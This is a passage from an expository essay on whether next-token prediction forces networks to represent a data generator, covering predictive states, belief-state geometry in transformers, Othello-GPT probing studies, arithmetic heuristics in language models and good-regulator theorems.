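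No predictor can do better than one that uses the whole past. A predictor that uses only the predictive state does exactly as well, because all the pasts in that state give the same probabilities for the future. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic* because it keeps everything that matters for the prediction.

Shalizi and Crutchfield then consider any other way of classifying pasts that predicts futures of every length as well as the predictive states do. If one of its classes contained pasts from two predictive states, the forecast for that class would be a weighted average of two different distributions. For example, a class that mixed the walker's positions 2 and 3 equally would give "left twice" a probability of 1/18, which is wrong at both positions. The entropy of such an average is always higher than the weighted average of the two distributions' entropies, so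 the classification would predict worse than the predictive states, contrary to the assumption. Each class must therefore lie inside a single predictive state, except for pasts with probability zero, such as one in which the walker steps through a wall.

The rival's class therefore determines the predictive state. A variable has at least as much entropy as anything it determines, so the rival needs at least as much memory as the predictive states. If it needs exactly as much, its classes are the predictive states with different labels. In this sense, the predictive states are the *minimal* sufficient statistic of the past.

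The entropy of the predictive state is the *statistical complexity* of the process, written C_μ. It is the average number of bits about the past that an optimal predictor of the whole future has to retain. For the walker's five positions it is

$$C_\mu = \tfrac{4}{13}\log_2\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{13}\log_2\tfrac{13}{3} \approx 2.30 \text{ bits.}$$

This measures working memory, not the length of the program. Describing the walker's automaton took about 130 bits, but a predictor that runs it only has to store which of the five positions the walker is at.

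The *excess entropy*, E, is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future. The past bears on the future only through the predictive state, so E equals the information that the state carries about the future. That can't be more than the entropy of the state itself:

$$E = I[\text{past};\text{future}] \le C_\mu.$$

The two are equal only if the starting state can be worked out from the future. A long enough walk touches both walls, which are four steps apart, so a reader can count back to the walker's starting position. The walker's excess entropy is therefore also 2.30 bits, which is the total penalty, on average, for a predictor that joins a long walk without information about the walker's position.

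In a process that repeats its last token 90% of the time and otherwise switches to the only other token, the predictive state is the last token, so C_μ is one bit. But the future gives only a noisy indication of what that token was, so E is about 0.53 bits. An optimal predictor therefore has to store one bit to get about half a bit of information about the future. E depends only on the observed sequences and is only a lower bound on the amount of information a process stores, so Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against treating it as that amount.

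### What a recurrent network must carry, and a transformer need not

The minimality proof applies to predicting the whole future, but ordinary language model training scores only next-token predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor of a limited stretch of the future can merge states that differ only after that stretch, without losing accuracy. Three classes are enough to predict the walker's next token: left end, interior and right end. The walker spends 2/13, 9/13 and 2/13 of its time in them, respectively, which gives an entropy of 1.20 bits, about half the statistical complexity.

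A recurrent network can't make this saving. It reads one token at a time and carries forward only a vector h, which it updates with a function F and turns into probabilities with a function G:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1}) = G(h_t).$$

Shalizi shows in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that if a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the next step, and a predictor can update it recursively, then it is also sufficient for predicting the whole future.

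Suppose two pasts leave the network with the same h. The network then gives the same next-token probabilities after both, and since we are assuming these are right, the true probabilities must also be the same. Whichever token comes next, F produces the same new h for both pasts, so the probabilities for the token after that are also the same, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every future has the same probability after both pasts. Pasts in different predictive states must therefore leave the network with different values of h. For example, if a recurrent network had the same h at the walker's positions 2 and 3, then after an L it would have the same h at positions 1 and 2. But another L is impossible at position 1 and has probability 1/3 at position 2, so the network would be wrong at at least one of them.

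This is a theorem about the inside of a network, and it needs no assumption about simplicity. Even for recurrent networks, though, it sets only a minimum on what h distinguishes, so a network that packed the entire history into the digits of h would satisfy it. It doesn't imply that a linear probe can read the state. It also assumes perfect prediction, and a network with slightly higher than optimal loss may have merged states whose differences rarely matter.

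The theorem does not apply to transformers. A transformer's attention layers can look back at every token in the context window for each prediction, so the past does not have to pass through a single vector. At position 3, a transformer could compute only "interior", discard the rest, and recount the Ls and Rs when the next token arrives. Vafa and colleagues found networks that seem to merge states with the same legal next tokens.

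Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that a transformer which predicts as well as possible will have all the information about the future spread across its layers at each position. Their intuition is that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually predict worse. This is convincing for a recurrent network, but a transformer can recover the distinction from the earlier tokens, so experiments are needed to find out whether transformers keep it.

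### The geometry of beliefs

Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's claim about next-token prediction and call this kind of intuition natural but not formal. They use computational mechanics to turn the intuition into a prediction about activations.

Their data come from *hidden Markov models*, generators that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. Unlike the walker's position, the hidden state may remain uncertain no matter how many tokens the predictor sees. The best a predictor can do is maintain a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every token.

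One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which we can call "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". A predictor that starts with no idea where it is in the cycle can have any of these beliefs early on:

| Tokens seen | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
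| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, so all the beliefs that a process can produce together form a shape. Shai and colleagues predicted that a trained transformer would contain this shape.

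The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's most likely token with probability 0.85 or either of the others with probability 0.075 each. After a single A, the belief about the current state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), because the B could come from a change of state or from noise. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region of itself, and repeating these maps in every possible order produces a fractal.

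Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on next-token prediction with a context of ten tokens. They recorded its *residual stream*, the vector of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. For each input they calculated the correct belief b and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that best fit

$$b \approx Wa + c,$$

where a is the residual stream after the last layer. The fitted points reproduced the fractal.

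A regression from 64 numbers to a flat triangle might produce a shape by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the prediction loss. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs still recovered the shape on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The result also avoids the problem with the walker's position, which is a linear function of the tokens. A Mess3 belief is not linear in the tokens, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities after every token.

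But Mess3 can't show that the network retains more information than it needs to predict the next token. The probabilities of Mess3's hidden states and the next-token probabilities can each be computed from the other with a linear formula, so a network that represented only the correct next-token probabilities would contain the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues designed their second process to distinguish beliefs about the hidden state from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. No single layer of the trained transformer represented these beliefs well, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them well. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's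 representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%.

This is the most important finding for the view, because the three-class shortcut predicts the opposite. It is also less secure than the Mess3 result, because combining the layers gives the regression more numbers to fit with, and the shuffling and cross-validation controls were for Mess3. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So optimal prediction alone doesn't explain the linear geometry, which reflects what training tends to find.

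### Other architectures, and worlds made of parts

Experiments soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks, to which the theorem applies. Shai and colleagues cite a June 2024 experiment on the same processes they had used. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the geometry as universal across the recurrent networks and transformers examined so far.

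Size is a more serious obstacle, because a belief over every possible position in a realistic board game has far more dimensions than any residual stream. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) investigated one way around this, which is to keep a separate belief about each part of the system. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that a token had five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so a joint belief about the whole system varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in all. The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which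 are a more elaborate recurrent design, also came closer to the separate beliefs than to the joint one, though less cleanly as the networks grew.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An optimal predictor can no longer treat the five processes separately, because it can't tell whether a token is informative about all of them or about none. Yet the transformers settled on representations with about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded them only later, at a rate that depended on the noise. For a while, at least, they represented the processes as separate even though this made their predictions less accurate. The result is encouraging for those looking for simple structure in networks, but it counts against the idea that the demands of prediction fix the representation. In these processes, too, each belief corresponds one-to-one with a next-token distribution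 for its part, so the experiment tests how the network arranges its predictive information, not whether it looks beyond the next token.

The parts a predictor tracks may not be the generator's actual parts. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that any process with two streams of tokens is equivalent to a pair of automata that respond to each other's outputs, however the data actually arose. They note that one process may divide into parts in several ways, and do not settle which division a transformer favours. Single processes have the same problem, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. At most, prediction can identify a smallest model equivalent to the generator.

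### Language models and ordinary text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in models that had never been trained on the processes generating their input. They gave six open language models, with up to about nine billion weights, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

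The models predicted less well than this suggests. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, typically did about as well as a lookup table based on the last three to five letters. The high R² values are also partly an artefact. When Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, probes could still recover much of the full process's belief in three of the four process families, presumably because the activations record recent letters anyway. Probes usually recovered more of the belief from the real sequences once it depended on enough letters, and in two families they found more than the next-letter probabilities could account for. So there is evidence of decodable state in large models, but a raw R² of 0.9 overstates it.

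Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state. As a language model generated ordinary prose, he pushed its activations at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions formed a ring, and from one token to the next the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text.

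A probe recovered the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, a probe on a control network reached 0.41, even though that network was trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of what the first probe decoded therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effect on recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. The average activation for each direction is better evidence of that knowledge. He measured it only before the first switch in each document, so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create a false ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the first network best, and it fitted the control no better than a typical order.

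Searches for hidden variables that researchers did not build into the data have found very little so far. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in a language model's activations on natural text. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

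### Does the network use its beliefs?

All the probing results are about whether the generator's state can be decoded from the network's activations, which is the middle sense of "model". Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether their transformer carries out Bayesian updating, and the linear fit can't show whether it does. Later experiments have intervened on the activations.

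Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer on two automata that responded to each other, and found a separate belief about each (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced one of these beliefs with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the network's output about 98% of the way from its original prediction to the one matching the new belief. Partial edits had intermediate effects. However, the method did not work for every process they tried.

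Balcells and colleagues made similar changes to the language models. Editing the belief in the last third of the layers moved the output towards the prediction for the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone. But a belief includes the next-token probabilities as a linear component, so editing the belief also edits the prediction, and that component alone could explain the result. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed beliefs in ways that left the next-token probabilities unchanged. They could detect these changes in later layers, but it remains unresolved whether such changes affect predictions beyond the current token.

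The equivalent test for the walker would replace the encoding of position 3 with that of position 2. The next prediction should stay the same, since all three moves have probability 1/3 at both positions. If the walker then moves left, a network that updates its stored position should rule out a second move left. A network that recounts the tokens would still give that move a probability of 1/3, even if a probe could read the position perfectly at every step.

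## The view that many local rules can compress as well as a model

People who reject premise 4 hold that a network can predict well, and therefore compress well, by collecting many small regularities that don't together form a counterpart of the generator. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the human types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line of that conversation. The machine would pass a test of conversational ability, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

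Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is only a capacity for intelligent behaviour. It didn't matter for that purpose that nobody could build the machine, but it matters a great deal here. If a conversation has 100 points at which ten different continuations would make sense, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so it fails premise 1 for the same reason as the long tables for the walker. A short program might be able to print the table, but then the program would be the short description, and the question would be what the program contains.

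### How few bits a list of rules takes

Local rules are a much better candidate because they take few bits to write down. The standard example is the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and a straight line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. The player then turns over the discs in between. Each way for a move to be legal is a *pattern* made up of an empty square, a direction, and the number of opposing discs before the player's own. The board has room for 1,036 patterns, with 672 along its rows and columns and 364 along its diagonals.

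Alice needs about 11.6 bits to specify each pattern by one of 64 squares, one of eight directions and a run of one to six discs, so she could list all the patterns in about 12,000 bits. A general statement of the rule would take perhaps a few hundred. But the best-known Othello network trained on 20 million games of about 60 moves each. Spread over those 1.2 billion moves, the longer list adds only 0.00001 bits per move, which is too little to detect by measuring the loss.

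Adding a pattern shortens the total code if it saves more than the 12 bits needed to describe it. A learner can therefore pick up patterns one at a time, shortening the code with each, and never arrive at the general rule. The shortest description still uses the general rule, but the data give a learner almost no reason to find it. This is the best argument for the view, although the list of patterns works only for a predictor that already knows what is on the board. A network that sees only the moves has to work that out as well.

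### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to investigate whether sequence models memorise surface statistics or represent the process that generated the data. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights. In its 20 million training games, both players chose at random among the legal moves, so the right prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The input is a list of squares, such as D3 and C5, and includes no information about colours, turned discs or the existence of a board.

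A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with about 98% accuracy, but a linear probe managed only about 75%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The network tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and a linear probe for that distinction reached 99.6%.

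Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with what simple features of the input already predict. For Othello, guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game is right 61.8% of the time. Occupied squares are also easy to identify, because a square stays occupied once its name appears in the input. Disc colours are harder to recover, because a disc can change colour many times.

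Both teams then tested whether the network uses its board. They edited the activations so that one disc changed sides, and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the network got an average of 2.72 squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues reduced this to 0.10 by adding the probe's direction to the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, and the network's moves still fitted those boards. These results show that the network computes its outputs from the generator's state, which is half of the definition of a model in use.

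Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. An essay on Nanda's website, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggests that many early circuits (sets of components that together carry out some task) might jointly compute one representation of the board, which many later circuits each use. The essay leaves open what kind of computation those circuits perform.

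### The rules that write and read the board

Four researchers in a 2024 training programme led by Nanda tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves, and how it then computes the legal moves from the board.

In the first step, attention heads, which copy information between positions in the sequence, identify which squares have appeared in the input and therefore which are empty. For the colours, the researchers traced one rule in detail. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. An earlier neuron blocks this if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't check whose pieces occupy the squares, so it sometimes fires wrongly, and later layers then correct the board. The same arrangement elsewhere on the board does not trigger an equivalent rule. Throughout the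 early layers, the network's estimate of a square's colour often rises and falls before it settles, as one would expect if it combined the outputs of many fallible rules.

In the second step, they found neurons that respond to the patterns themselves. They scored each neuron with F1, a measure that is 1 only if the neuron fires in every position that contains one of its patterns and in no others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for some group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 (numbering from zero), such neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

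The researchers then switched these neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. Switching them off in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves, perhaps evening out the probabilities. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is also a useful heuristic because edge and corner squares are rarely playable early in the game.

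Their best guess was that Othello-GPT runs on a bag of independent heuristics, but they called the report interim and said they could not rule out that the network had also learned a succinct algorithm. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind the A4 rule, also presents the idea that the network has many similar rules as a hypothesis still to be checked.

### Is a parallel algorithm just many local checks?

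Finding many local checks doesn't by itself show that a network lacks an algorithm. At school, people learn to add from right to left, carrying as they go. A parallel circuit for binary addition can find every carry at once, because a carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. For numbers with eight binary digits, this takes 36 checks. Each tests for an unbroken run that ends in a particular way, much like an Othello pattern. Someone who examined the gates one by one might report a bag of heuristics, even though the circuit adds perfectly.

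This reply works well for Othello-GPT's second step. Any parallel method for finding legal moves has to check something like the 1,036 patterns, and the best pattern neurons do so almost without error. If the network's outputs depend on those checks, it uses a model of the rule for legal moves, even though no single part of it encodes that rule.

The reply gives less support to the first step. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a process that updates the board after each move, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. The A4 rule is part of the update, and it is sometimes wrong. These errors don't rule out an exact circuit, since a messy but exact one could also contain false branches that later parts cancel. But nobody has yet shown that the rules for the colours fit together into such a circuit. On present evidence, the reply supports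 only the claim that the network has a decodable board and uses it, not that it has the dynamics a full model in use would need.

The binary adder is an algorithm because one short instruction generates all 36 checks, and the corresponding checks for numbers of any length. Computer scientists call such a family of circuits *uniform*. Perhaps any set of rules that a short description can generate should count as one algorithm. Othello's patterns would then count, since they all follow from a one-sentence rule.

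But the sentence may exist only in the mind of the person describing the network. One network could apply a single mechanism at every square while another learned 1,036 unrelated detectors, and both would predict the same moves. If the training games never used one corner of the board, though, only the first network could work out which moves are legal there. Its weights could also be given a shorter description. The A4 rule has no equivalent elsewhere, which suggests that Othello-GPT is more like the second network, at least in the first step.

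In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for shared structure in how the network encodes the board. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Their probe learns one vector for each square, one for each state, and a single map to combine them. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. The square vectors also formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, and edits made with this probe changed the network's moves as intended.

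The saving is less impressive than it looks, because a choice among three states needs only two directions per square, which already reduces the ordinary probe to 65,536 numbers. The shared structure is also in the encoding of the board, so it doesn't show that the rules for updating the board share any structure.

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, use the term for information in a network's activations about the true causal process. By that definition, decodable state is enough, even if heuristics produced it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts exploiting superficial statistics with continuously maintaining a representation of the board. Othello-GPT may do both, by using superficial statistics to maintain that representation.

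### Later checks on Othello-GPT

Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Their team includes two of the four researchers from 2024. They trained decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity from the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons in several layers with the trees' output. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted those neurons instead.

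They also switched off only the neurons that detect one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the moves they should, but in about two-thirds of the positions where the pattern made the move legal, the network kept at least a tenth of the move's probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

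Their most useful result for the opposite view came when they removed the directions that a probe uses to read a square of the board and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance. So the network seems to have only one linear encoding of the board at that layer. A bag of rules that went directly from moves to predictions would not need a shared encoding like this.

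Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes a different account of the first step, in which attention copies each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that turned the disc over. This approximation agreed with the attention layers' effect on colours about 82% of the time. He also tested whether individual neurons carry out specific rules for turning discs. He kept only the neurons that matched the rules in force at a given move and replaced the others with their average activity. In most layers, this predicted the turned discs no better than replacing every neuron with its average. Maar considers this mild evidence against the heuristics account, but cautions that he tested one narrow set of rules and that his code may contain a bug.

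Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Most empty squares are playable late in the game, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at this stage, and reduces the average number of wrong squares from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network appears to combine a quick heuristic route with a slower one through the board, and a low loss can't show how much each contributes.

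Othello-GPT's predictions get worse as the game goes on. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% at move 58. Checking only the network's top choice misses this, because that choice is almost always legal. The probability given to illegal moves adds at least 0.11 bits to the code for move 58, so late in the game Othello-GPT falls slightly short of even a predictive match.

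Training data make a large difference too. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. After two openings that led to the same board, the model predicted a move in one case and rejected it in the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Both networks learned from games with the same rules, so the existence of a compact generator doesn't determine what a good predictor learns about it.

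### Arithmetic from rules of thumb

Random Othello is an artificial task, so evidence from ordinary language models is important. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Arithmetic has no hidden board, so the question is whether the network carries out the steps of the operation, such as borrowing and carrying.

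The researchers first looked for the components that matter by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measuring how much the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the main model in the study, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to recover most of the performance. They then plotted when each neuron fires. One fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's size or remainder. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

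Weak rules can pick out an exact answer if enough of them apply. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule leaves many candidates, but only 158 satisfies all four.

To test whether the model relies on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and it fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number chosen at random from types that didn't apply. The researchers also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training. The same kind of mechanism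 was already responsible for most of the arithmetic in the earliest version that could do sums well, and they found no sign that a different method had come first.

Such rules compress well without being the shortest description. About 500,000 sums have a total of at most 1,000, and a table of them at ten bits per answer takes about 5 million bits. If each neuron's rule takes 30 bits to state, 3,200 rules take about 100,000 bits. The school method of addition takes perhaps a few hundred bits and makes no mistakes, but Llama3-8B makes some. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

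Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the column-by-column method hard to apply. They think models that read digits separately might work differently.

Later work has found more order among the rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had examined. The models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours, and add two numbers roughly by adding the angles. A neuron that responds to even numbers, or to numbers ending in 8, could be one small part of this mechanism. If so, the rules do share a short description, which in this case describes something the network does. *On the Biology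 of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, reports a less unified method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another looks up the last digit that 6 and 9 produce, and together they give 95. Like the method that uses circles, this one does not carry a 1 from column to column.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that such departures from the generator's steps are possible very generally. An automaton with a fixed number of states takes T steps to read T tokens. A transformer can reproduce the automaton's state after every token with a number of layers proportional to log T, and for a large class of automata this number needn't grow with T.

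*Parity* is the simplest example. The automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It changes state when it reads a 1 and keeps its state when it reads a 0. Each token is an instruction to "switch" or "keep", and two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one. For example, two switches make a keep. A first layer can combine instructions in pairs, a second can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 tokens, and no layer has to process the tokens one after another. The same method works for any automaton, because each token determines the next state for every possible current state.

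Parity also has a shortcut that needs only one round of attention. Attention can average the tokens, which gives the proportion of 1s. Multiplying this by the sequence length gives the number of 1s, and a further layer decides whether that number is even. The recounting method for the walker works the same way. As with the walker, a network that takes either parity shortcut uses the state but skips the dynamics.

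A network that skips the dynamics can predict typical inputs well but fail on unusual ones. In 100 random bits, for example, the number of 1s is nearly always between 30 and 70. A network that has learned which of those numbers are even will predict parity almost perfectly, though almost no examples in its training data show that 90 is even. A heuristic that covers only the usual range can therefore give the data practically the same codelength as the true rule. Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned to predict many automata almost perfectly on sequences like those in training, but did worse when the sequences were longer or had a different proportion of 1s.

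Defenders of the world-model reading can use this theory to support their view. At any layer, a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed about previous moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only at layer 5, only a later layer can use it to work out the board after move 21. As Nanda and colleagues note, updating the board move by move would therefore take about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game has up to 60 moves. Since its architecture rules out updating the board this way, it seems unfair to conclude from the absence of such updating that the network lacks a world model.

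The logarithmic shortcut would in principle need only six rounds for 60 moves. But for Othello it would have to represent what a series of moves does to every possible board, and 64 squares with three states each allow about 3 × 10³⁰ boards. Liu and colleagues' general construction is impractical here because the network's width grows with the number of possible boards. A network of realistic size has to use either some special structure in the game or approximations, and Maar's weighted copying of colours looks like such an approximation.

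The limit on depth therefore explains why a network might rely on heuristics even if the data came from a simple process. It doesn't show that the network uses a complete world model. If anything, it confirms that an eight-layer transformer can't contain Othello's dynamics as a sequence of updates, however well it predicts. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn step-by-step solutions that worked on longer sequences, but they had to change the training so that the network wrote out each intermediate state and its attention favoured recent tokens.

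## The view that a model is forced only under further conditions

Liu and colleagues obtained step-by-step solutions only by imposing requirements that ordinary next-token training lacks. Selection theorems address the general question of what a system must be good at, besides predicting one dataset, before it has to contain a model. People who rely on these theorems reject premise 4 as it stands but accept it under certain conditions. Much then depends on which of those conditions a short code for the training data already meets.

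### A regulator that needs no model

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each state with an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

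Suppose an optimal regulator, in some state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could shift a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well by always taking the same one. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

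But a function can be constant. If bolting a door keeps everyone out whatever they try, a regulator that always bolts the door satisfies the theorem. The proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to infer the state. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, considers the original paper's title and summary about as misleading as any in mathematics. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains a version in which the regulator sees only evidence about the state. In that version, the regulator acts *as if* it had first worked out the probability of each state, but it need not actually do so.

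A preference for short descriptions can satisfy this theorem's simplicity condition, but that condition only rules out unnecessary randomness.

Control theory has a much stronger result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formalised in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it as the rigorous replacement for Conant and Ashby's theorem. In a linear system, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances, and still does so when the system differs slightly from its specification, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a sine wave, for example, it needs an oscillator. Because the principle concerns dynamics inside the controller, it comes closer than any other theorem in this section to showing that a model is in use. But it assumes perfect control and robustness to variation, and compressing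 a fixed dataset requires neither. Nonlinear systems also have no equally general version.

### Notes for a question nobody has asked yet

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data about the system, stores a note, and loses access to the data. A message then specifies which of many decision problems it faces, and it must choose an action from the note and the message alone. Wentworth proves that if the choices are always optimal and the note holds as little information as possible, the note is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior (the probability of each state of the system, given the data).

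If two sets of data give the same posterior, the best choice is the same for both in every decision problem, so writing different notes for them would store unnecessary information. If they give different posteriors, the theorem assumes that their best choices differ in at least one of the possible problems, so using the same note for both would sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The notes for two sets of data therefore differ exactly when their posteriors differ, but the theorem doesn't specify how a note encodes the posterior.

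Suppose someone watches the walker and writes a note, and a colleague later has to answer a question using only that note. If the question is always about the next token, the note only has to record whether the walker is at the left end, in the interior or at the right end. If the colleague could be asked enough different questions, the note has to record which of the five positions the walker is in. A similar argument shows that predictive states are minimal, except that the colleague has to predict the whole future instead of answering questions.

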